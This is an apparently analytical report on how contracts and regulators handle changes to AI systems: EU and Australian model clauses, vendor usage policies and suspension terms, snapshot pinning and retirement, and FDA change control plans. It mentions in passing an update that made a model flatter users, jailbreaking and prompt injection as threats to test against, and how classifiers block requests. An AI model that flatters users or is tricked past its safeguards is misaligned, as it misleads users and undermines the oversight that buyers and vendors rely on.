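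The exclusion for planned changes gives the supplier a lot of control, since the supplier writes the plan. An entry such as "periodic upgrades of the underlying language model" could exclude almost every later model change from the definition. The buyer has some protection, because the documentation must describe planned changes in detail, explain how the system will remain compliant and include the test reports. However, the supplier only has to provide this documentation on delivery. A buyer should ask for the list of planned changes during the tender and reject any entry that broad.

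The exclusion is fairly new. The first draft, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Naves, 2023), counted any change after delivery that affected compliance or altered the system's purpose. Naves based it on terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The light version for lower-risk systems, published in German as *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für KI ohne hohes Risiko* (European Commission, 2025), keeps this wider definition but attaches weaker consequences to it. The supplier must update the documents, prove compliance when the buyer asks, and correct any breach immediately, but there is no conformity assessment or audit.

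The high-risk wording also leaves a gap when an integrator holds the contract. It requires a new assessment when the system is "Substantially Modified by the Supplier", so if the developer replaces the underlying model, the integrator could argue that somebody else modified the system. The argument seems weak, since the integrator chose to sell a product that depends on that model, but a buyer can rule it out by adding "or by any of its suppliers". The technical documentation also helps, because it must describe the licences and other contractual arrangements for third-party models. The buyer can use those terms to see how much warning the integrator will get from the developer, and therefore the most warning the integrator can safely promise.

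### Blank annexes and regulation by contract

The clauses leave the buyer to set most of the requirements that determine whether a change affects compliance. They require an "appropriate level" of accuracy and refer to Annex G for the details, but Annex G contains only an instruction to describe the required levels of accuracy.

Suppose a city buys a system for deciding benefit claims, and an update lowers its accuracy from 96% to 92%. If Annex G requires the system to decide at least 95% of an agreed set of test cases correctly, the update affects compliance, and the city can order an audit unless the supplier had planned for the change. If the city left the annex blank, it has to argue about whether 92% is "appropriate". It could point to the accuracy declared in the instructions for use, but the supplier chose that figure.

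The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells has made this criticism since the first version of the clauses. In 2023 he called them "primarily an empty regulatory shell", and in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* he found that the 2025 update changed almost nothing of substance. He expects buyers to fill the annexes by citing technical standards, negotiating with the vendor, or asking bidders to propose their own measures. In each case the buyer becomes a "rule-taker", working to limits that the vendor or a standards committee has written. The few buyers with the skill to write demanding annexes would probably have written similar terms without the clauses.

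More broadly, he criticises "regulation by contract", in which governments rely on each public buyer to impose safeguards that a regulator could impose on every vendor. In practice, a town council has to do part of a regulator's job without a regulator's staff or powers. He would prefer an independent authority that approves public purchases of AI and certifies the standards behind them.

The drafters concede some of this in their commentary. They accept that the clauses are not a full contract and, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, that even the light version may not be proportionate for every system. In effect, they reply that buyers should treat the clauses as a framework and adapt them. This has some merit, because no single accuracy figure could suit both a translation tool and a fraud detector. O'Connell, in *Beyond the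 Buzzwords*, also welcomes the clauses as a framework but warns that procurement officers still have to turn them into concrete requirements.

The reply explains why the annexes are blank, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't fill them in. Slaughter and May found that the commentary gave little guidance on doing so. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of worked-out options for each annex, which would probably help small buyers more than another revision of the definitions. One of his criticisms, that the 2023 light version had no default clause on corrective action, is out of date because the 2025 version has one.

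### Australia's clauses

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published the second version of its AI model clauses on 17 March 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* reports that they cover a broader range of uses than the first version. The Australian Government Solicitor, the legal practice that helped to draft them, describes two main cases in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). In one, a seller uses AI while providing a service, for instance when a consultant drafts reports with it. In the other, a seller builds an AI system for the buyer, such as a chatbot for a government website.

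A seller that builds a system must comply with the laws and policies in force when it signs and, under clause 3.2.1, with new ones that the government introduces during the contract. A new rule can therefore force a change to the system. In early 2025, for example, the government directed its agencies to remove all products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. If a later direction banned the model inside an agency's chatbot, the seller would have to replace the model, and the agency would then be running a system it had never tested. The clause is useful because it saves the agency from renegotiating whenever policy changes, but it works best with a right to test the replacement and an agreement on who pays for the work.

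Clause 5.1, on human oversight, requires the seller to design the system so that people can effectively oversee and monitor it. It also sets requirements for the seller's oversight staff and specifies what information the buyer's staff must receive. Human oversight helps with obvious failures, because an official who reads an abusive or absurd answer can report it. A separate term, which Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) calls a "circuit breaker", requires that the system can be stopped immediately. Oversight is less useful against gradual decline. Someone who checks 20 answers a day would expect about one error at a 4% error rate and between one and two at 8%, and could easily miss the difference for weeks.

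Clause 6.2.4 deals with decline more directly, requiring the seller to ensure that its training, testing and monitoring identify discriminatory results, bias, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and "model drift". The AGS summary explains the last two together, as cases in which flawed training data or other factors lead to inaccurate or nonsensical outputs. That describes bad output rather than drift, which a seller can identify only by comparison with an earlier measurement. A buyer should therefore record the system's scores at acceptance and write them into the contract. According to Johnson Winter Slattery, the seller must notify the buyer when the system causes harm, disrupts critical infrastructure or leads to a breach of the law, so a change in behaviour alone would not trigger the duty to notify.

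The strongest control over change in the Australian clauses may be the requirement that a seller get the buyer's approval before using AI to provide a service. The buyer can also list systems that the seller must not use. The strength of the approval requirement depends on what the buyer approves. If it approves "Claude" by name, the seller can move through several generations of the model without asking again, whereas approval of one snapshot for one task means the seller needs fresh approval for every successor. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that constant review of individual uses could delay a large project. A sensible compromise would be to approve a model family for low-stakes work and a snapshot for anything that affects individuals.

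These clauses are also templates that buyers have to complete. The Digital Transformation Agency offers them as guidance only and tells buyers to add clauses for any risk they don't cover. That takes skill, and it matters more because Australia has no comprehensive AI statute. Hall & Wilcox's *AI procurement in Australia* advises organisations to manage many of the main risks through procurement and contracts. Users of one government purchasing panel still seem to find this difficult. Pollock (2026), in *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance*, reports that they asked for clearer guidance on AI provisions and warranties, among other things. The agency did publish new guidance on AI procurement in December 2025.

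### Tools for smaller buyers

A county sheriff or a small city is unlikely to have a lawyer who specialises in AI. IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, gives such buyers a process to follow rather than contract clauses. It covers defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and its product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. It helps with change control mainly by making monitoring part of the purchase, so a buyer that follows it has to decide before signing who will check the system later and what information they will need.

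The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local American public agencies that San José started in 2023, shares templates among its members. The templates include a vendor agreement and an AI FactSheet, a form on which the vendor describes how its system works and performs. A shared template gives a small city more bargaining power, because a vendor that refuses the terms is refusing them to many potential customers. But a completed FactSheet describes only the version on sale at the time, so the city should require a new one whenever the vendor changes the model.

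The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F*, a procurement guide from an American think tank, has the most demanding terms on change. It recommends that contracts for every AI system bought by a police force, court or prison require notice of any system change and re-validation after updates, and give the buyer a right to refuse updates that change the risk profile. For systems that pose a substantial risk, it also recommends independent validation and audit rights for outside experts.

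These recommendations are only three lines in a checklist, so an agency would have to turn them into workable clauses. Read literally, "any system changes" would include every adjustment to server routing, and a vendor that reported them all would bury the important notices among trivial ones. The guide also doesn't specify who carries out the re-validation, how soon, or whether the agency can use the updated system in the meantime. For a tool that summarises police reports, the contract might give the agency ten working days to test the new version on a fixed set of old reports, and keep the old version in use until the test is finished. This would resemble the evaluation window in GSA's clause, except that the agency could also reject the new version.

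### What private buyers negotiate

Companies rarely publish the contracts they sign, so the evidence about private deals is mainly practitioners' advice and published templates. A guide from the Oregon State Bar describes the EU clauses as "rapidly becoming" a source of best practice for private buyers, but it cites law firms' recommendations rather than a count of contracts. It also warns that even the light version may be overkill in many cases, such as when a marketing department uses AI to draft text that its staff will check.

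The Society for Computers & Law, an association of British technology lawyers, has written clauses for commercial deals. One set is for off-the-shelf products, and a "pro-customer" set is for bespoke systems. The clauses mostly divide duties and costs between the parties. Sanchez-Graells points out that they share the main weakness of the EU clauses, which is that they leave the detail to schedules with no default text.

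Advice to private buyers usually begins with notice of material changes. A definition of "material" that depends on the vendor's judgment is of little use, as OpenAI's "fairly subtle" GPT-4o update showed. A buyer does better to list events that either side can verify, such as a different model or snapshot, a new upstream provider, an edited system prompt or a change to the safeguards. Vendors will reasonably object to giving weeks of notice for every edited prompt, so a buyer could accept advance notice for a new model and a monthly log of everything else. The log would at least help the buyer trace a fault later.

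Audit rights are harder to get from a vendor with thousands of customers, which will often offer security certificates and independent auditors' reports instead. These can show that the vendor follows its own procedures, but they are unlikely to show that an assistant handles a bank's mortgage questions worse than it did last month. To detect such a decline, the bank needs permission to run its own questions through the live product, and it should check that the vendor's standard terms don't prohibit automated testing.

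A buyer that contracts with an integrator also needs terms about upstream providers. The buyer can ask for a list of the companies whose models the product uses, notice before that list changes, and a promise that the integrator will forward any notice it receives from a developer within a few days. An integrator can make these promises even if the developer refuses to negotiate, since they concern only what the integrator knows and does.

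Wiggin notes that vendors usually don't guarantee outcomes. An Australian term requires sellers to carry out quality checks to ensure accurate outputs, and Mallesons, commenting on that term, calls accuracy and reliability "inherent issues" with AI systems. Vendors' caution is understandable, because they can't foresee every question users will ask.

A narrower guarantee is easier to accept. The vendor can promise a minimum score on a fixed set of the buyer's own cases, marked by an agreed method. This also handles change well, because the vendor may replace the model as often as it likes as long as each new version meets the minimum. It won't protect the buyer against faults the cases don't measure, such as flattery when the cases test only factual accuracy.

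### Refusing an update

The table compares the main designs, with GSA's clause for reference.

| Design | Trigger | Notice | Right to test | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU clauses, high-risk | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Updated documents after the change | Audit once a year and after a substantial modification | None |
| EU clauses, light | Any change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Updated documents after the change | Proof of compliance on request, but no audit | None |
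| Australian clauses | New law or policy; harm or breach of law; drift that the seller's monitoring finds | After harm or a breach of law | Seller tests and monitors | Buyer approves AI use in services; a built system must have a stop control |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Any system change | For every change | Re-validation after updates | Yes, if the update changes the risk profile |
| Negotiated private contract | "Material change", as the contract defines it | As agreed | As agreed, often through auditors' reports | As agreed |
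| GSA clause | Replacement of a model; harmful material change | Successor access for 30 or 15 days, with reasonable efforts; seven days after identifying harm | Government's own benchmarks on the live system | None, but the government can suspend use |

Only the Council's guide recommends an explicit right to refuse an update, and the value of that right depends on how the vendor delivers the system. An agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can leave the old version in place. A customer that calls a snapshot by name can keep using it until the developer retires it. But if all customers share one service, the vendor would have to keep an old version running for a single buyer, and few vendors would agree to that at an ordinary price.

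An agency that refuses an update to a shared service usually has to leave the service. The Council's guide also recommends a right to terminate for convenience, for poor performance or over concerns about rights, and the agency needs that right to make its refusal effective. It also needs time to move to another product, so the contract should require the vendor, if it can, to keep the old version running for a fixed period after a refusal.

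Refusing an update is also risky, because an update that makes a model's answers worse may also close a security hole. A contract can require the vendor to supply security fixes separately from changes to the model's behaviour. This is feasible when the flaw is in the software around the model. But when the developer has fixed a weakness by retraining the model, the buyer can't have the fix without the new behaviour, and has to decide which version is riskier.

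## What do vendors' usage policies and model-retirement terms bind?

A vendor's standard terms mostly place duties on the customer, whereas model contract clauses mostly place them on the vendor. The customer's duties come through a usage policy that the vendor writes and can often change without the customer's agreement. The standard terms also give the customer little right to keep using the model it tested, because promises about retirement tend to appear in the vendor's documentation rather than the contract.

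### How a web page becomes a contract term

A usage policy on a vendor's website binds the customer because the contract incorporates it by reference, meaning the contract names the policy and makes it part of the agreement. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* both do this. A customer that breaks the policy therefore breaks the contract, even if nobody on its staff has read the policy.

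Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side can normally claim lost profits or other indirect losses from the other, but this protection doesn't cover a customer that breaches the usage restrictions. The customer must also pay for claims that third parties bring against OpenAI over the forbidden use, and the agreement's cap on liability doesn't apply to those payments.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers people who reach its Claude models through a cloud company, a reseller or another firm's product. A city that buys from an integrator has signed nothing with Anthropic, so Anthropic would probably find it hard to sue the city over the policy. However, Anthropic can suspend the integrator if any of the integrator's users breaks the rules, so one careless customer could interrupt the service for the others. A buyer can ask the integrator to keep its customers on separate accounts, which would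 at least make it easier to suspend only the offender.

### Who can change the policy

OpenAI can change its agreement and policies by posting a new version online. If it decides "in its sole judgment" that a change materially affects the customer's rights or obligations, it gives at least 30 days' notice, or less if a change in the law requires it. Other changes take effect on the day it posts them. A customer that keeps using the service accepts the new terms.

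A customer that objects may stop using the service or terminate under the agreement's termination section, which allows termination only when the other side commits a material breach, becomes insolvent or closes down. A customer that stops using the service still owes any minimum spending it has committed to. Anthropic's standard terms, by contrast, let the customer terminate at any time. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them or gives notice, except for legal changes, which apply at once. It also promises to email customers about updates. The 2023 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* incorporated Google's policy "as may be updated from time to time", a phrase that doesn't guarantee notice.

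A signed order form gives a customer the best protection in OpenAI's agreement. Changes to the usage policies don't apply to an order that both sides signed before OpenAI announced the changes, apart from legal changes and terms for newly launched services. Orders placed through an automated web page don't get this protection. The order form also ranks first in the agreement's order of precedence and the usage policies last, so a clause in a signed order can permit something the policies forbid. The protection from policy changes ends at renewal, when the policies then in force apply, so a buyer should compare the old and new versions before renewing.

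Governments often start from vendors' standard terms. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the vendor's usage policy applies by default when a US agency buys AI as a commercial product. The vendor doesn't have to give the agency wider rights than other customers. An agency can negotiate, and if a contract contains GSA's clause, that clause now prevails over conflicting vendor terms.

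Negotiation can delay the effect of a vendor's changes, as the federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* shows. It covers agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft. A new usage policy doesn't apply until the agency's current order ends, unless the agency buys more services before then. An agency that adds 50 licences in the sixth month could therefore accept a new policy for the whole order without noticing. If Anthropic stops supporting a country where the agency uses Claude, the agency normally gets six months to move.

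### What the policies prohibit

The policies share obvious bans, such as those on child sexual abuse material and help with terrorism, which Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists first. The differences matter more to a buyer, especially the uses that a vendor allows only on conditions. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and it sets its limits in a licence instead of a service contract. The table uses the 2024 Llama 3.1 licence.

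| Developer | Examples of prohibited uses | Allowed on conditions | How the rules change | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons, political campaigning, social scoring | High-stakes actions with human review; national security and police work with approval | By posting; 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the change material | Case by case, for one partner and one use |
| Anthropic | Weapons, surveillance, decisions in criminal justice | High-stakes recommendations with a qualified reviewer and disclosure | 30 days after posting or notice | Tailored contracts for some governments; adjusted safeguards for approved security and biology work |
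| Google | Violent extremism, help with self-harm, illegal activity | Automated decisions about people's rights with human supervision | "From time to time", in its 2023 preview terms | Educational, documentary, scientific, artistic or public-benefit grounds |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | Military use, illegal activity, unlicensed professional practice | Products whose makers tell users about known dangers | A new licence with each release | US national security agencies and their contractors, since November 2024 |

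The entries on Google's exceptions and human supervision are based on a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, so a buyer should check them against Google's own text.

Anthropic's policy treats general information from a city's housing-benefit assistant differently from an answer about one person. The assistant needs no special controls to explain what the law provides. If it determines whether a particular resident is eligible, a qualified person must review the result and have the power to change it, and the resident must be told that the city used AI. The city can skip the review for a decision wholly in the resident's favour if the law permits, but not for a reduced award. The city's specification should state whether the assistant will give general information, determine eligibility or do both, because a resident who asks "am I entitled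 to this?" can easily lead it from the first to the second.

OpenAI's rules on training may affect a buyer that wants to stop using its models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit customers from using its models' output, including labels, scores and rankings, to train a substitute for those models. A company can use an OpenAI model's answers to compare products, but it would probably breach the policy if it later used those answers to train a replacement for the model. The policy exempts uses that the customer's contract expressly permits.

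Vendors grant exceptions, mostly at their own discretion. OpenAI may require written terms, and its approval covers only the partner, use and conditions it has reviewed. Anthropic tailors its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A buyer should have any exception written into the signed order, because OpenAI's agreement supersedes earlier emails and conversations, including a salesperson's assurances.

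### Three changes of wording

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" use. The Verge Today's *OpenAI is softening its stance on military use*, citing The Intercept, reported that the company had removed the phrase but kept its ban on weapons development. In its changelog, OpenAI described the revision as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", so a customer that read only the changelog would not have learned that the phrase had been removed.

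OpenAI's usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 bans national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". Suppose a military logistics office wanted to summarise repair manuals. The 2023 policy would have forbidden this, the January 2024 revision apparently allowed it, and the current policy probably requires OpenAI's approval. Because the policy can change while the task stays the same, the office can't rely on a legal opinion from the year it first asked.

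Anthropic, by contrast, has widened the scope of its rules for high-risk uses. BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) reported that the rules applied to consumer-facing products and not to dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas describes the version of 15 September 2025 in the same way. The current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies the rules to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation".

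In October 2026, a bank that used Claude internally to rank mortgage applications probably didn't need to have a qualified person review each recommendation or to tell applicants about the AI. By mid-November it had to do both. These are reasonable protections for applicants, but they could make the system cost much more than the bank had budgeted under the old terms. A buyer in that position would want a contract that either freezes the policy or lets the buyer leave when a new rule makes the system uneconomic.

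The third change, which looks smaller, concerns professional advice. According to Practice Source, OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", for example on law or medicine, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The 2026 version prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice. The new wording puts the duty more clearly on the company that offers an advice service, and seems not to cover a person who asks about their own lease. An integrator that sells a legal assistant to the public should read it as a rule about its product.

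### From refusal to suspension

Enforcement usually starts inside the product. The model may refuse a request because it was trained to, or a classifier may block the question or the answer. Most of these refusals and blocks lead to no further action. Anthropic says a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and in some fields customers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

Vendors also check how customers use their services. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes both automated systems and human review. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025), Google uses classifiers to detect suspected abuse on its cloud service and may then log prompts for investigation. Anthropic's terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service.

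If a vendor concludes that someone has broken its rules, it can restrict access. Anthropic may warn the customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the service. OpenAI's agreement allows it to ask a customer to suspend an individual user, and OpenAI suspends the user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. It can also suspend all of the customer's access, usually after reasonable efforts to give notice. Its policy offers an appeal.

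OpenAI has lowered its threshold for suspending customers. Its 2023 *Business Terms* allowed suspension for "repeated or material violations" of its policies and promised reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the problem first. The 2025 agreement requires only that the customer "violates" the agreement or a policy. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes there has been a violation. Its standard terms also allow suspension for legal or supply problems, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* counts such clauses on 250 of the 343 platforms it follows.

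Enforcement can also change how a system behaves. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed adjusting safety settings as a possible response to a violation. The customer's staff might mistake a stricter setting for a worse model. The contract should therefore require the vendor to tell the customer when it has restricted the account and why.

The companies publish the sanctions they may impose, but their policies don't specify how many blocked requests lead to a review or how long a review takes. Anthropic's transparency page mentions warnings but doesn't clearly commit the company to giving one before every suspension. A hospital whose doctors routinely ask about overdoses therefore can't tell how likely it is to be suspended. It could negotiate a named contact, advance notice except in emergencies, and a promise to suspend only the account at fault.

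### When the rule and the refusals differ

Changing a usage policy doesn't alter the weights of an existing model. The model's refusals come from its training and from classifiers that engineers update on a different schedule from the policy. Many of the policy's rules also depend on information the model doesn't have. A model that recommends rejecting a mortgage application has no information about whether a qualified person will review the recommendation, and a model that helps to test a network usually can't verify that the owner agreed to the test.

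An update can therefore make a model refuse something the policy permits, and the customer has only a weak remedy. OpenAI warrants only that its services materially match its documentation, which OpenAI writes, and Anthropic supplies its service "as is" under its standard terms. The federal version of Anthropic's terms adds a warranty that the services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in line with the model cards, which are published descriptions of each model. A new refusal would rarely prove that Anthropic had intended the services to operate differently from those descriptions.

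Even a contract that permits a very broad range of uses may not ensure that the model will perform them. Tillipman's article in Washington Technology points out that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows all lawful uses, while OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the classifiers it runs and updates. The published parts of the contract don't settle whether the permission or OpenAI's discretion prevails. Any buyer that needs a sensitive task done should list it in the contract and define repeated refusals as a service failure that the vendor must fix by a deadline.

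An update can also make a model do something the policy forbids. Suppose a police contractor's assistant used to refuse to suggest whom to arrest, but answers after an update. Anthropic's policy still prohibits this use even though the model now answers, so the contractor is in breach as soon as its staff rely on the answer. A buyer that depends on refusals to keep its staff within the policy therefore needs its own control, such as a filter or a review of samples.

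The buyer can test the refusals after each update, but it should get written permission first. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to bypass its safeguards, although it allows evaluation and benchmarking. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its limits) without prior authorisation. Testing with 500 ordinary benefit questions should cause no trouble under either policy, but 500 forbidden requests could look exactly like an attack, and the buyer could lose its account in the middle of an acceptance test.

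### After the weights have been downloaded

When a customer downloads open weights and runs them itself, the developer loses most of these means of enforcement. It can't see the prompts, update a classifier or suspend the account, and the customer can fine-tune the model to remove many of its refusals. The developer still has the licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, incorporates an acceptable use policy and lets Meta terminate the licence after a breach. The user must then delete the model, but Meta would first have to find out about the breach and would probably need a court to enforce the deletion.

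Some licences contain no usage restrictions for the vendor to enforce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that does not limit what people use the software for.

Open weights leave a buyer less exposed to the developer's changes. The developer can't replace a model on a machine it doesn't control, and it is doubtful whether a later edit to its policy would bind somebody who accepted the earlier version. But a buyer that wants limits on an integrator's open-weight system, including limits on further fine-tuning, has to write them into its own contract. It also can't assume the safeguards in the developer's online service come with the weights, because the classifiers around that service are often separate software.

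### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

OpenAI's name "gpt-4o" was an alias that could point to different snapshots, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A buyer can't always tell whether an undated name is an alias or a snapshot, so they should ask the vendor and have the answer recorded in the contract. Usually only API customers can choose between the two. A buyer of a finished chat product normally gets whichever version the vendor is serving.

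Vendors differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. Anthropic has promised in its documentation at least 60 days for publicly released models, and the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot got 61 days by Law Zava's calculation. OpenAI gave developers about three months before it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025. Google published a retirement date for Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 that fell exactly a year after its release, so customers could plan from the start.

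The standard contracts promise less than this. Anthropic's commercial terms set no separate notice period for retiring a model and let Anthropic end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's agreement lets it update the services at any time. If an update materially reduces functionality, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. ConductAtlas found the same five-day period in the version dated January 2026. Five days is too short to test a replacement properly, and OpenAI could argue that retiring a model does not reduce functionality if the successor is better.

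A customer might argue that OpenAI warrants conformity with its documentation, and that the documentation includes its published retirement dates. This argument is plausible but untested. Copying the published notice period into the signed order as a minimum would be much safer. Law Zava also advises buyers to list every model that their contracts and integrations depend on and look up each retirement date. This matters most for products from integrators, because the buyer may not know that a retirement date exists.

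### Whether to pin a snapshot

Pinning means requesting a snapshot by name so that the model stays fixed. It makes tests much easier to interpret. If a city's benefits assistant scored 96% in March and 91% in June on the same questions, a pinned model lets the city rule out new weights and look at its documents, its prompt and the vendor's servers. Pinning also lets the buyer choose when to change models, so that a tax office doesn't get a new one the week returns are due.

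However, a snapshot fixes only the weights. The vendor can still change the safeguards and the hardware the model runs on, and the routing fault that affected Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would also have affected customers who had pinned a snapshot. Pinning, like refusing an update, also means missing fixes the developer makes through training, including better resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. The risk grows over time because attackers have longer to learn which tricks work on an old model.

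The vendor will also still retire a pinned snapshot eventually. If the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot's life of about 14 months were typical, a buyer with a three-year contract would face at least two forced moves, even if it adopted each new snapshot on its release day. Each move would combine more than a year of changes, making it harder to find the one that broke a prompt. A customer on an alias gets smaller changes more often, but may discover them only when users complain.

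For a system that affects people's money, health or rights, pinning is usually the better choice, provided the buyer uses it to schedule changes, not avoid them. The buyer can keep the pinned version in service and run each new one on the same test cases soon after release, comparing accuracy, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. It can then switch once the new version passes, well before the old one retires. For low-stakes work, such as drafting internal newsletters, an alias saves this effort, and a bad update does little harm before somebody notices it.

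## When does an update need fresh approval?

A buyer that has pinned a model and chosen when to replace it may still need permission from someone outside the contract. Regulators clear medical devices, security officials authorise cloud services, and military lawyers review weapons. Each approves a tested version, so once the software changes, the evidence describes a product no longer in use. A review can take months, and some developers change their systems every few weeks. Repeating the full review for every update would keep the evidence current, but it would also give vendors a strong reason to leave known faults in place.

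Approval regimes have to separate changes that need a new review from those that don't. Their tests differ because each regime was designed to protect something different.

| Regime | Change that triggers a new review | Who first judges the change | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly changes the intended use | Manufacturer | The regulator can approve them in advance, with tests they must pass |
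| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Unplanned, and affects legal compliance or alters the intended purpose | Provider | Exempt if the provider covered them in its first assessment |
| Cloud services for US agencies (FedRAMP) | Likely to have a real effect on security | Cloud provider | Routine changes need no special notice |
| US defence software pathway | No standard trigger for a changed model | Programme office | Left to each programme's own plans |
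| Weapons reviews under Article 36 | A new weapon, or in many readings a modified one | The state | No common rule |

### The predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer. A manufacturer normally has to make a new marketing submission before it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For the riskiest devices, almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires one. A company that retrained a diagnostic model every quarter might have to make four submissions a year.

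In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such changes before they happen. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make any change in the plan without seeking approval again, as long as it follows the plan's methods. The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The current edition, from August 2025, has the same title and three-part structure. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but the law can require a new submission for a change outside the plan.

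Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The FDA has cleared it for scanners from two manufacturers, and the company expects to retrain it for a third.

The plan starts with a description of modifications, in which the company must specify the change and the performance it expects afterwards. "Periodic improvements to the model" would be too vague. The company might instead write that it will retrain the model on images from the third manufacturer's scanners and that the software will then accept those images. The description can cover changes that engineers make by hand and those that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

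The modification protocol then sets out how the company will develop, test and release the change. It covers data collection, retraining, evaluation and the update procedure, and it sets the pass criteria in advance. The FDA wants test data that was not used in training, generally from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Otherwise the model could pass by relying on patterns specific to a few hospitals.

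The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol addresses the risks. For example, retraining on the new images might make the software worse on the old ones. The assessment would identify that risk and cite a test on the two original scanners.

Before releasing an update, the company checks whether the plan's description includes the change and whether it has followed the protocol. If both are true, it records its analysis in its own quality system and releases the update. If either is false, it has to work out whether the ordinary rules require a new submission. They usually will, because a plan contains only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, not smaller ones.

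### When an update misses its accuracy floor

Suppose the protocol requires the retrained software to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs on images from the new scanner. The company tests it on 300 X-rays of patients who have the condition, and the software finds 264, or 88%.

The company can't release this version under the plan. The FDA counts a failure to meet the performance criteria as a possible deviation from the plan, and a device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law. Selling such a device is illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. But a manufacturer doesn't have to make a planned change, so the company can keep selling the version that the FDA cleared. It could also send the FDA a new submission for the 88% version, or ask the FDA to authorise a change to the plan that lowers the floor.

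After a failed test, the most tempting option is to retrain the software and test it again, but retests need limits. A version that finds 88% of cases on average has about a 16% chance of finding at least 270 of 300 by luck. If the company tested three such versions, each on a fresh set of images, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one would pass. Reusing the same 300 images would be worse, because engineers would learn which cases the software had missed. A good protocol therefore fixes the number of attempts and requires the company to record the failures.

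The minimum performance in the company's plan is a regulatory requirement, and a hospital's contract may set a higher minimum. If the contract promises 94%, an update that scores 91% still complies with the plan but breaches the contract. The FDA recommends that the product's labelling disclose the plan, explain that updates may change performance, and describe the changes as the company makes them, for example in a version history. Even with this information, the hospital should ask for notice before each update and test the new version on some of its own images.

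### What a plan can't cover

The FDA limits plans to specific improvements within the device's intended use, so our X-ray company couldn't use one to start diagnosing lung cancer. *Indeterminate Change*, an article on the FDA Law Blog, reports that a 2024 draft on plans for all devices, with or without AI, recommended "only a limited number" of modifications. The article also criticises one of the FDA's examples of an unsuitable change, involving hospital arrhythmia alarms, because the change didn't seem likely to create a new risk. If specialist lawyers can't tell why a change falls outside a plan, manufacturers will probably ask the FDA first. The agency encourages this, although its early feedback doesn't authorise anything.

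The main benefit of a plan, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes, is that the manufacturer avoids a new application for each covered change. This benefit is greatest when the manufacturer trains its own model. If the X-ray company had built its product on another developer's language model, it would have to describe a successor that doesn't exist yet. It could write strict tests for any replacement, but it couldn't say much about what would change, and the developer might retire the current model before a replacement had passed.

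Congress also dealt with the risk that many small changes add up. Most devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device, the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, a new device must be compared with the version before those changes. A competitor therefore can't rely on improvements or compromises that the FDA has reviewed only as a plan.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

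The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", regardless of its contract terms.

A "substantial modification", as in the EU's high-risk contract clauses, is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Compliance means meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include accuracy, data quality, documentation and human oversight. An update can raise average accuracy and still meet this definition, for instance if it makes the system less accurate for older applicants.

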